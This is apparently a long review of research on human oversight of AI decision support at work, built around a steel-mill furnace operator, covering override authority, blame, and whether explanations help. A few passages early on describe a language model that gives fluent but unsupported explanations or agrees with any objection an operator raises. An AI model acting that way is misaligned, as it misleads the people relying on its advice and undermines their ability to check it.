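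Research on human–AI teams uses the word "teammate" loosely. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 experiments on such teams. Nearly half of the experiments studied what the review calls an assistant, a system that acts only when a single user tells it to.

### AI agents as teammates

If the mill adds a language model to the control screen, the operator can type "Why 12 degrees?" and get an answer, or mention the thin slab and get a new figure of 8. Explaining a recommendation and revising it are two of the things that only a colleague could do before.

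Qadri and colleagues at Google studied an AI agent in more than 20 of the company's teams. Over five months, "Team Agent" produced more than 11,000 responses in the teams' chats and other shared workspaces. It could answer questions, summarise discussions and act without being asked, for example by filing a software bug that people had mentioned in a chat. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, and looked for people with positive views as well as people with negative ones.

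Team Agent often missed a team's unwritten conventions, which disrupted work. People also disagreed about what it was and how to treat it. Many accepted its independence only as far as they thought it left their own agency intact, and felt it should earn more freedom gradually, as a new colleague might. The study did not measure anyone's sense of agency. Some of its authors had built the agent, but a separate group of researchers designed the study and analysed the interviews.

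Being able to ask a question helps only if the answer is informative. In a theoretical paper, *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model's fluent explanations can hide weak evidence. This would be a particular problem at the mill if a separate program had calculated the 12 degrees, because the language model might then only be producing a plausible reason for that program's output.

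It is also unclear why such a system changes its recommendation when an operator objects. If it lowers a setting from 12 degrees to 8 after the operator mentions that the slab is thin, it may have recalculated with better information, or it may agree with any objection. The operator could test this by raising a bad objection, but would have little time to do so with a slab due in two minutes.

Language-model agents can adapt to a team much better than a fixed display can. Team Agent had a separate memory for each team and let people customise its instructions. But an agent can also change for reasons unrelated to the people it works with. Lou and colleagues point out that a model update, a new safety policy or access to a new tool may alter what the "same" agent does, sometimes without users noticing. The operator's colleague may change their habits too, but is unlikely to start judging slabs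 differently within a few days and forget the old method.

AI agents also differ from colleagues in how they bear blame. According to Lou and colleagues, shared norms and accountability limit what human teammates do, but don't bind an AI agent in the same way. If an operator follows an agent's recommendation and the steel comes out too cold, the agent may apologise, but it has no job or reputation to lose, and the operator can still be blamed because their name is on the shift log.

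The employees in the Google study also had choices that many workers lack. They signed a consent form before the agent joined their team, and they could add a tag to stop it from reading a message. They could remove the agent from a chat, whereas the furnace operator cannot remove the recommendations from the screen.

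## Decision authority on paper and in practice

The mill's rules give the furnace operator formal authority to refuse a recommendation, but the operator may lack effective authority, the practical ability to refuse. The mill's records may not show whether an operator has this ability, because the log contains the same keystroke whether the operator checked the recommendation and agreed with it or had no real chance to refuse it.

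### What it takes to refuse

Effective authority has five conditions:

| Condition | What the furnace operator needs |
|---|---|
| Information | Readings that would reveal whether 12 degrees is wrong |
| Skill | Enough experience of setting the furnace to interpret those readings |
| Time | Long enough to check them before the next slab arrives |
| Freedom from penalty | No loss of pay, standing or employment for a reasonable refusal |
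| An override that takes effect | A zone 3 that stays at the temperature the operator chooses |

A single missing condition can make the right to refuse useless. The telecommunications salespeople knew their customers well enough to judge a sales lead, but many lost their jobs in the conflict over the system's recommendations. An operator may have plenty of information, skill and time, but if the "Apply" button does nothing, the system will cool zone 3 whatever the operator decides.

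Employers control most of these conditions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on supervising AI agents from the research institute Data & Society, argues that the organisations deploying the agents determine whether users have the time, authority and resources to act. Time may be the easiest condition to remove by accident. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* argues that the timing of advice, condensed information and a heavy workload can make a person's review of a case less thorough while their formal authority stays the same. The paper tests this in a simulated welfare office where language models play the officials, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens to real officials.

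Operators may also be able to refuse only a limited number of recommendations. An operator can perhaps refuse any one of them, but the supervisor is likely to ask questions after the tenth written reason in a shift. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models overrides as a budget, so using one today leaves fewer for tomorrow. It compares the model with records from St. Louis, where caseworkers assign homeless people to shelter and housing programmes. The caseworkers departed from the usual pattern of assignments more often when places were open, which fits the idea that an override then sacrifices less and attracts less scrutiny. However, the researchers reconstructed the usual pattern from the data as a rule, so the caseworkers were not overriding advice on a screen.

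A low override rate is hard to interpret. If a mill's operators refuse 2% of recommendations, the software may be excellent, or the operators may be afraid to override it. To find out which, the mill would have to examine what operators did when the software was wrong.

### Assistant, arbiter and manager

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) examines how authority works in practice through interviews with 16 people in the United States who regularly used an AI or other decision-support system at work. Six were physicians and five worked in banks. The other five, grouped under "management", ranged from two crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at the participant's workplace, where the participant also demonstrated the system.

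Lee and colleagues asked who issued the decision that mattered (authority) and who had to justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences (accountability). The answers led them to three roles that an AI system can have:

| Role of the AI | Systems in the study | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Diagnostic support for physicians | The worker | Decide, and answer for the decision |
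| Arbiter | Automated loan approval | The system | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Scheduling, hiring and allocating resources | The system, by default | Comply, or justify doing otherwise |

Physicians treated checking and overriding the assistant as an ordinary part of the job. "We make the final call," said one radiologist, who wanted the software to warn when a scan was of poor quality or unlike the ones it had learned from. Experienced physicians preferred brief signals to compare with their own judgment, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from. The software gave everyone the same output.

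Bank staff had to explain loan decisions that a system had made. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. A loan officer recalled two customers in very similar situations. The system approved one and denied the other, and the officer could only apologize to the customer who was denied. Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to add such information or change the result. These workers had neither formal nor effective authority over the decisions, but customers still expected them to answer for the outcome.

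Lee and colleagues describe software as having a "manager" role whenever an organisation expects people to follow its output and anyone who departs from it has to say why, even if the software doesn't give orders. The recruiting director could reject what the system recommended, but said that once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

By this test, the furnace software is formally an assistant but functions as a manager. The rules leave the decision to the operator, who must give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

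Workers can also have more power in practice than the rules give them. One of the crew members said that when someone came to check whether staff were following the scheduling system, they followed it for a while and then went back to doing what they wanted. A supply chain analyst complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else", because other people's work depended on the same plan. Ignoring the system also gives workers no say in the plan itself. The same crew member wondered why one colleague was always assigned to the bar, and whether the system was rewarding speed. Refusing an assignment would not have answered that question, and there was no obvious person to ask because staff now talked less to managers and to each other.

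The three roles help describe how workers differ, but the study cannot establish that the roles cause those differences. Nearly all the assistants were in healthcare and all the arbiters in banking, so some of the apparent effect of role may come from the profession. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not interview employers, designers, customers or patients.

### Answering for more than one can decide

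Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the bankers' problem, in which workers remain accountable for results after some or all of the authority has moved to an AI system. Supervisors may face this gap too. Lee and colleagues cite *Caught in the Loop* (Özdemir et al., 2026), which describes frontline supervisors under algorithmic management as taking on accountability for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest.

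Some supervisors keep the power to decide. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, describes their managers as "context probers" whose interventions are closely tied to the software's tracking. This contradicts theorists who expected companies to consider the data more reliable and leave such managers no decisions to make.

An employer can widen or narrow the gap between workers' authority on paper and in practice without changing the software. *AI and Job Quality*, a report on frontline workers by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes customer service agents in India who used AI software during calls and text chats. The software suggested solutions to the customer's problem and warned agents when a conversation sounded heated or they were speaking too fast. Some employers made clear that these prompts were only suggestions. At other companies, agents had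 to follow them except, perhaps, in extreme circumstances.

Agents in both groups remembered prompts they had judged wrong, but those who were free to act on that judgment felt more autonomy and more control over the quality of their service. Some employers used the software's assessments of calls only for coaching, so agents could adopt whatever made sense. Others used the assessments in performance reviews, often without considering the circumstances of a call, and the results seemed arbitrary. Partnership on AI gives no figures for these differences, and the companies may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already trusted their staff.

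Accountability can distort a decision even when the worker has every right to make it. Following the system needs no defence, because it is what the organisation expects. Suppose the furnace operator expects three times as much blame for cold steel after a refusal as after following a recommendation, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the software is wrong and their own setting is right. If the blame for a bad result after following counts as 1, the two choices compare as follows:

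- **Follow:** 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- **Refuse:** 0.3 × 3 = 0.9

An operator who wants to avoid blame will follow the software, although refusing would be right more than twice as often. Refusing becomes the safer choice only when the operator is more than 75% sure that refusing is right, and the effort of writing a reason raises that threshold further. The operator in this example has the information, skill and time to make a better decision, and a working override, but lacks one condition, which is freedom from penalty.

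### Moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the moral and legal force of a failure, which protects the technology and those behind it. Data & Society applies the term to people who have to supervise AI agents without the authority or resources to do it well, and who are then held responsible for failures that others shaped. The furnace operator is an obvious candidate, because the operator's name is on the shift log whatever the software recommended.

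*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether people assign blame in this way, using real money. Sixty people first chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity received 40. Before choosing, some of them read advice written by GPT-4 or by another person that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. A further 633 people, a representative US sample, then decided how much to punish the decision-maker for each combination of advice and choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

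| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Selfish advice, which the person followed | 4.34 |
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Generous advice, which the person defied | 6.12 |

Evaluators punished people somewhat less for following advice and more for defying it. They punished even generous choices slightly more when the advice had been selfish, spending about 2.2 points compared with 1.9 when there was no advice. Punishment did not differ significantly between advice from GPT-4 and advice from a person.

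Evaluators still held the decision-maker mainly responsible. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), their average answer was 27. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for GPT-4, so evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to the human adviser. If the same holds at work, an operator who follows the software gets some protection from blame, though perhaps a little less than one who follows a colleague. But the experiment was about selfishness, and the evaluators could see which choice was the generous one. People may judge an honest technical mistake differently, especially if the worker had good reason to trust an expert system.

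In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked overseers how responsible they felt. The 274 participants watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

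Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to it and understood the situation less well. The number of options otherwise made no significant difference, so people with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Those with one action still formally had a choice, because they could reject it, but they hardly ever did, and rejecting it would not have saved the drone.

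These overseers felt less responsible, but ratings of the developer's responsibility were much the same however many actions were available. This resembles the earlier finding that people who give orders do not take on the responsibility that those obeying them stop feeling.

Restricting participants to one action did improve their decisions in the first nine situations, when the simulated AI never removed the right answer. Participants with two actions did no better than those with six. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether to require human oversight at all where performance improves only once the human has no meaningful choice. They also warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices" that preserve a feeling of responsibility without giving the overseer any way to prevent harm. Their participants were novices and no real drone crashed, so the effect could be much larger or smaller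 among professional overseers.

### When an override helps

A worker with full effective authority may still use it badly. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a trap policymakers fall into when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. The human improves the results only by overriding recommendations that are wrong.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 900 right. Two workers, Ana and Ben, each review all 1,000:

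| Who reviews the recommendations | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Ana | 150 | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| Ben | 80 | 60 | 20 | 940 |

When there are only two possible answers, overriding a recommendation corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them reverse wrong recommendations. The share is 75% for Ben and 40% for Ana, so only Ben's overrides raise accuracy.

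Ana spots errors much better than chance. Only 10% of the recommendations are wrong, but 40% of the ones she suspects are. She still makes the results worse because she acts on her suspicions, and most of them are wrong.

The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a worker to improve on its results. Ben catches 60% of the system's errors and wrongly rejects about 2% of its correct recommendations, which improved the old version's results. If a new version gets 980 of 1,000 right and Ben's skill stays the same, he will correct 12 errors but wrongly reject about 22 correct recommendations, lowering the total to 970.

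This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. If one of Ana's 60 corrections prevented an explosion, it would justify the 90 needless ones. *Budgeting Discretion* considers such a pattern, in which most overrides bring a modest gain and a few bring a very large one, for instance by getting someone into housing before an imminent safety crisis.

### What experiments have found

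Experiments suggest that people improve on an AI system's results when they are better than it at the task, and otherwise tend to make them worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. To compare studies with different scoring, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

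People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses were in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which are closer to accepting or refusing a recommendation than writing tasks are. Relative skill mattered most. The combination beat both people and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

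One set of experiments in the review used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. People who identified birds well could tell when the AI was wrong. People judging hotel reviews did little better than chance without the AI, and were probably no better at knowing when to overrule it.

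These experiments used older, mostly non-generative AI. The same team found the same pattern in a newer analysis that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, and had included 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

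In the newer analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The furnace operator and the software, by contrast, each produce a complete answer for zone 3, and only one can be used. AI systems have improved faster than the people who oversee them, so human review will probably lower accuracy in a growing share of tasks, at least where the reviewer has no knowledge that the system lacks.

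### What happens in real workplaces

Outside the laboratory, workers often have knowledge that the system lacks. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) develops a theory of when such knowledge is enough to improve an algorithm's decisions, and concludes that even people who predict less accurately than the algorithm can sometimes improve them.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the decisions of call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool flagged the cases with the highest risk of a child's removal from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault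 had produced wrong scores in some cases. Using records up to the end of 2017, De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

Workers paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that met the criteria for a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed suggest they were right to worry, since social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

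Workers found false alarms harder to resist, investigating 57% of the cases the tool wrongly flagged, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of noticing when a score was too high. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed, but so may a sensible preference for caution when a child could be in danger.

The result has two weaknesses as evidence that people catch AI errors. The "correct" score was only what the model would have calculated from the right data, and it could still be wrong about the child. Most of the displayed scores were also equal or close to the intended ones, so the test provides little evidence about how people respond to a system that fails badly. Still, people in a real and serious job departed from a recommendation more often when the score behind it had been miscalculated.

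Few people have more formal authority than a judge, yet Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. Giving workers more power to refuse recommendations will not improve accuracy if they choose their refusals as poorly as these judges did.

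In commerce, the effect of overriding an algorithm depends on why people do it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at Alibaba's warehouses, where software specified which box to use and the order in which to pack the items. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed them down on average. The paper attributes some departures to workers having better information than the algorithm, and others to workers avoiding complicated instructions. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), a review of research on overrides, explains that the software did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended.

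Sun and colleagues then changed the software to anticipate what packers would do, and tested it by assigning orders at random to the old or new version. The change targeted the packages where deviations were most likely. Packers deviated on 24.5% of these with the new version, compared with 30.1% with the old one, and packed them 4.5% faster. The packers' deviations had contained information worth building into the system. At the mill, the operators' written reasons could be used to improve the system in the same way if someone read them.

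Results from retail experiments are similarly mixed. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested the effect of letting merchants at a car parts retailer override a data-driven tool. According to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, the power to override had a negative effect on average. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when there was little past data or the environment was very uncertain, but did harm when they gave in to pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

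These cases fit the conditions for effective authority fairly well, except for the judges, who had plenty of authority and mostly misused it. The call workers had information, because they heard the call and could look up the county's records, including the history that the tool had got wrong. They also had the skill to use it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the information and the skill were both important, but they could not vary either to test this.

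The skill may not last among workers who start after a tool is introduced. Allegheny's call workers had learned to assess cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job later would be as good at catching its mistakes. A physician in the study by Lee and colleagues said they had learned to judge cases independently before learning to use AI tools, because the tools had been too opaque to help early in training. A furnace operator hired next year, by contrast, may never set zone 3 without a recommendation on the screen. That operator would have the same right to refuse a recommendation as a colleague with twenty years on the furnace, but much less experience for judging when to refuse.

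## What explanations change

Showing an explanation with each recommendation is an obvious remedy for operators who lack the experience to judge it. The explanation could make the furnace operator feel more in control, improve the operator's decisions, do both, or do neither. Most experiments measure only one of these effects, and in at least one that measured both, one improved while the other got worse.

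### What a screen can explain

The mill could add any of five kinds of explanation to "lower zone 3 by 12 °C":

| What the screen explains | Example |
|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | Slab thickness −9 °C, zone 3 sensor −5 °C, gas price +2 °C |
| How confident the system is | Lower by 12 °C: 70%. No change: 30% |
| What it will do next | Zone 4 will rise by 5 °C in ten minutes |
| What goal it serves | Aim: prevent overheating |
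| What would have changed the output | If the slabs were 20 mm thicker: no change |

The figures for the inputs add up to the recommended 12 degrees. Software can produce such a list with SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

Albrecht, Quillien and Lucas (2024) used a classification from cognitive science to study how 54 people explained a vehicle's behaviour in 14 driving scenarios. Mechanistic explanations give causes, teleological explanations give purposes, and counterfactual explanations describe what would have happened under different conditions. On the furnace screen, the list of inputs is mechanistic, the aim is teleological, and the line about thicker slabs is counterfactual. A confidence figure or an announcement of the software's next move gives no reason, though it may make the software easier to predict.

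If the zone 3 sensor were broken, the list of inputs would show the operator that the recommendation depends on it. A confidence figure could mislead, because the software might report 95% confidence without having detected the fault. A statement of the aim would not reveal the fault, but it would tell the operator whether the recommendation is meant to improve the steel or save gas.

The wording of an explanation can also hide the sensor's role, as "conditions in zone 3" would, or reveal it, as "zone 3 sensor −5 °C" does. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) used a similar contrast in *A transparency paradox*, a study of passengers in self-driving cars in which vague explanations concealed the car's detection errors.

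### Announcing the next move

*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested whether people feel more in control of an automated system if they know what it is about to do. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft task. In the display that Pagliari and colleagues reproduce, the word "AVOID" appeared with an arrow, and a mark on a circle showed the direction the system had selected.

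The messages improved people's performance and made them more willing to accept the system. According to Pagliari and colleagues, they also strengthened people's sense of control, as the comparator model would predict.

The messages gave no reasons, so the gain must have come from predictability. The participants were also supervising a system that acted by itself, whereas the furnace operator makes the change to zone 3 and already knows what will happen there. An announcement would help the operator mainly with what the software does on its own, such as adjusting zone 4 afterwards.

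### Showing confidence

In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), people had to avoid an obstacle by going left or right. On some trials they chose the direction, and on others they had to take the system's choice. When the system showed how confident it was in each direction, people had a stronger sense of agency, performed better and were more confident in the decision.

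They also had a stronger sense of agency when they could not choose. This contradicts most experiments on free choice, including those in which Barlas gave people instructions from a robot. The researchers suggest that people made less mental effort when the decision was made for them, which would fit the earlier finding that people feel more in control when a choice comes easily.

The same team examined the result more closely in a follow-up. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, analysed data from 34 people. On each trial, participants watched a cloud of moving dots for 0.8 seconds and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. A sound followed, and they estimated the delay by choosing 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds. These are the average amounts by which they underestimated it, where a larger figure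 means stronger binding:

| Who chose the direction | No confidence shown | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 121 ms | 153 ms |
| System | 156 ms | 147 ms |

Vantrepotte and colleagues report the figures for the conditions without confidence. The other two can be estimated from their overall averages of 137 milliseconds when the participant chose and 151 milliseconds when the system did.

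When the system did not show its confidence, binding was again stronger on trials where the system chose, but when it did show its confidence, there was no significant difference. Vantrepotte and colleagues conclude that more explainable systems increase the sense of agency, but the table supports this only for trials in which participants chose for themselves. On those trials, the system gave no help unless it showed its confidence, so the comparison is between advice and no advice. On trials where the system picked the direction, which are closer to the mill, showing its confidence did not strengthen binding.

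In the same experiment, showing the system's confidence was most useful with the system that, judging by binding, made participants feel least in control. Participants worked with three systems, which were on average worse than they were, about as good, or better. When the systems showed their confidence, binding was strongest with the worst system (184 milliseconds) and weakest with the best (121 milliseconds). But when participants chose for themselves, seeing the system's confidence significantly improved their accuracy only with the best system.

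Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more effort into the task when they see that a system is unreliable, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency. The time estimates may instead have reflected effort or attention and had little to do with control. The team calculated binding as the raw error in people's estimates, without a baseline of involuntary movements, and did not ask participants to rate their control. Participants were also more confident in their own decisions than in the system's, even though binding was weakest when they decided without help. The team replies that being confident of an answer is different from feeling that one caused an outcome, which is true but doesn't establish which of the two the estimates measured.

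### Immediate and long-range reasons

A system can explain its present action or its overall plan. At the mill, an immediate reason might be that the next slabs are thin, and a long-range reason might be the goal of using less gas this week. Pagliari and colleagues proposed testing whether people feel more in control when they also know a system's long-range aims.

*Aligning Minds and Machines* (2026) tested explanations in simulated driving. Participants either controlled the car or relied on an AI system that gave immediate reasons, long-range reasons, both or neither. They felt less in control with the AI, but explanations restored part of their sense of control, particularly when the system gave both kinds of reason. In *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction*, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier driving experiment, where an indirect measure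 of agency was highest when the system gave both kinds.

The explanations in the 2026 experiment restored less control when participants had stated what they intended and the outcome contradicted it. We would expect this if people care about the result as well as the reason. Suppose the operator wants to keep zone 3 hot and the software's setting cools it. Given a good reason, the operator may agree that cooling was right, but they still didn't get the outcome they intended.

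Long explanations can slightly reduce people's sense of control over a decision. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, most of them studying business, ten imaginary decisions about things like hiring and budgets. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, but half also saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning. The students then rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision" on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who saw the reasoning averaged 3.73, compared with 3.84 for those who saw only a brief recommendation.

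The difference was small and statistically significant in only two of the six scenarios for which Margondai and colleagues report tests. Students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait linked to curiosity, felt slightly more ownership with the detailed reasons, though chance differences are likely when researchers compare so many subgroups. The students were also predicting how a decision would feel, with no job or money at stake. Still, the suggested explanation is plausible. Eight bullet points may make people think that the AI has finished the analysis and they only have to approve it.

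In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, by contrast, people who heard an AI's reasons said their answers were still their own. But those reasons were short and concerned moral dilemmas, on which people may already have had views. A short reason that someone can adopt may support their sense of having decided, while a long report may weaken it, but none of the experiments reviewed here compared the two directly.

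### Inspectors and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations improve decisions at work comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to approve or reject electronic circuit boards from photographs, with about ten seconds for each. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. In one condition workers saw only this score, while in the other they also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the board that looked abnormal. The team then ran a similar experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays.

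| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Images per person | 200 | 50 |
| Images with a defect or lesion | 28 | 7 |
| Share of these the AI detected alone | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Improvement with heatmaps | 7.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.3 to 12.0 | 1.1 to 8.3 |

The heatmaps showed people where to look. A worker who saw a highlighted corner could check whether a component was missing there, instead of searching the whole board in ten seconds. The heatmaps came from the same AI and did not make its scores more accurate.

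Much of the gain seems to have come from workers rejecting good advice less often. Senoner and Feuerriegel report in *Augmented intelligence* that workers without heatmaps were more than three times as likely as those with them to override the AI when it was right, and that workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. The second result is unusual, since people usually worsen the results of a system that is more accurate than they are. Senoner is chief executive of EthonAI, which sells AI software to manufacturers, and so has an interest in the result, but the team registered its hypotheses in advance and assigned participants at random.

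The experiment provides less evidence about whether the heatmaps helped workers catch the AI's mistakes, because it made so few. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI misjudged about five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. A display that merely persuaded workers to trust the AI would therefore also have raised their scores. The heatmaps may well have done more than this, but an AI that made more errors would test that better. The radiologists' AI was wrong on about five of 50 images, and the improvement there was smaller.

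### When explanations make decisions worse

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a fashion company. Employees received recommendations from an algorithm they could understand or from one they could not. They followed the recommendations more closely, and did better, when they could not understand the algorithm. DeStefano and colleagues suggest that employees who thought they understood an algorithm were too confident about correcting it.

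These results contradict each other less than they appear to, because in both workplaces people did better when they followed the algorithm more. The heatmaps led inspectors to override their algorithm less, while a readable algorithm led the fashion company's employees to override it more. Neither result shows that workers became better at telling good advice from bad, and the fashion company's two algorithms may have differed in more than readability.

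*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test because its AI was wrong half the time. The researchers altered the AI's input data to produce these errors. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgment, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw how much the car's features had contributed to the AI's answer. Participants never learned whether they were right.

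On average, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to examine why people followed wrong advice. They found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and that this perceived transparency was related to following wrong advice in three ways:

| Route | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
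| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

A negative figure means that people followed wrong advice less. Among participants who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent tended to follow wrong advice less. But people who found the AI transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with following wrong advice more. The total for following right advice, 0.174, was almost the same as the total for following wrong advice. People who found the AI transparent apparently followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

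Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the 12 tasks, so it is uncertain whether the explanations influenced people's answers through any of these. Someone who had changed several answers to match the AI might afterwards describe it as competent, or as responsible for the result, to justify having done so. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was also only 0.105, too small to be statistically significant with 200 people. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that these explanations helped, but little evidence that they did harm.

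If explanations do make people hold the AI more responsible, this would matter for people's sense of control as well as for accuracy. An operator who feels that the software made the decision may check it less carefully, even though the mill still holds the operator accountable.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects across the 53 studies that featured them. Of the 87 studies that compared people alone with people using AI, 76 reported positive results.

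### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for much of this disagreement. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, often without being aware of it. Many researchers had instead attributed overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, to mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

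Suppose the mill's software is wrong about one slab in ten, and the operator regards a badly heated slab as costing as much as 20 minutes of extra work. Suppose also that checking always catches the error. With these invented figures, the operator's options compare as follows:

| What the operator does | Effort | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows without checking | 0 min | 0.1 × 20 = 2 min | 2 min |
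| Works out the setting alone | 5 min | 0 | 5 min |
| Checks a chart of 40 sensor readings | 4 min | 0 | 4 min |
| Looks at the slabs to see if they are thin | 0.5 min | 0 | 0.5 min |

Without an explanation, the operator does best to follow the AI's recommendation. This remains true with the chart, which discloses more than anything else the screen could show, because reading it takes nearly as long as doing the job alone. Following stops being the best choice when the screen gives a one-line reason that the operator can check at a glance.

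Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments mostly resembled the chart. In one, people answered questions about a passage with an AI's help, and reading its explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed calories for each ingredient, which were just as hard to judge. People accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without.

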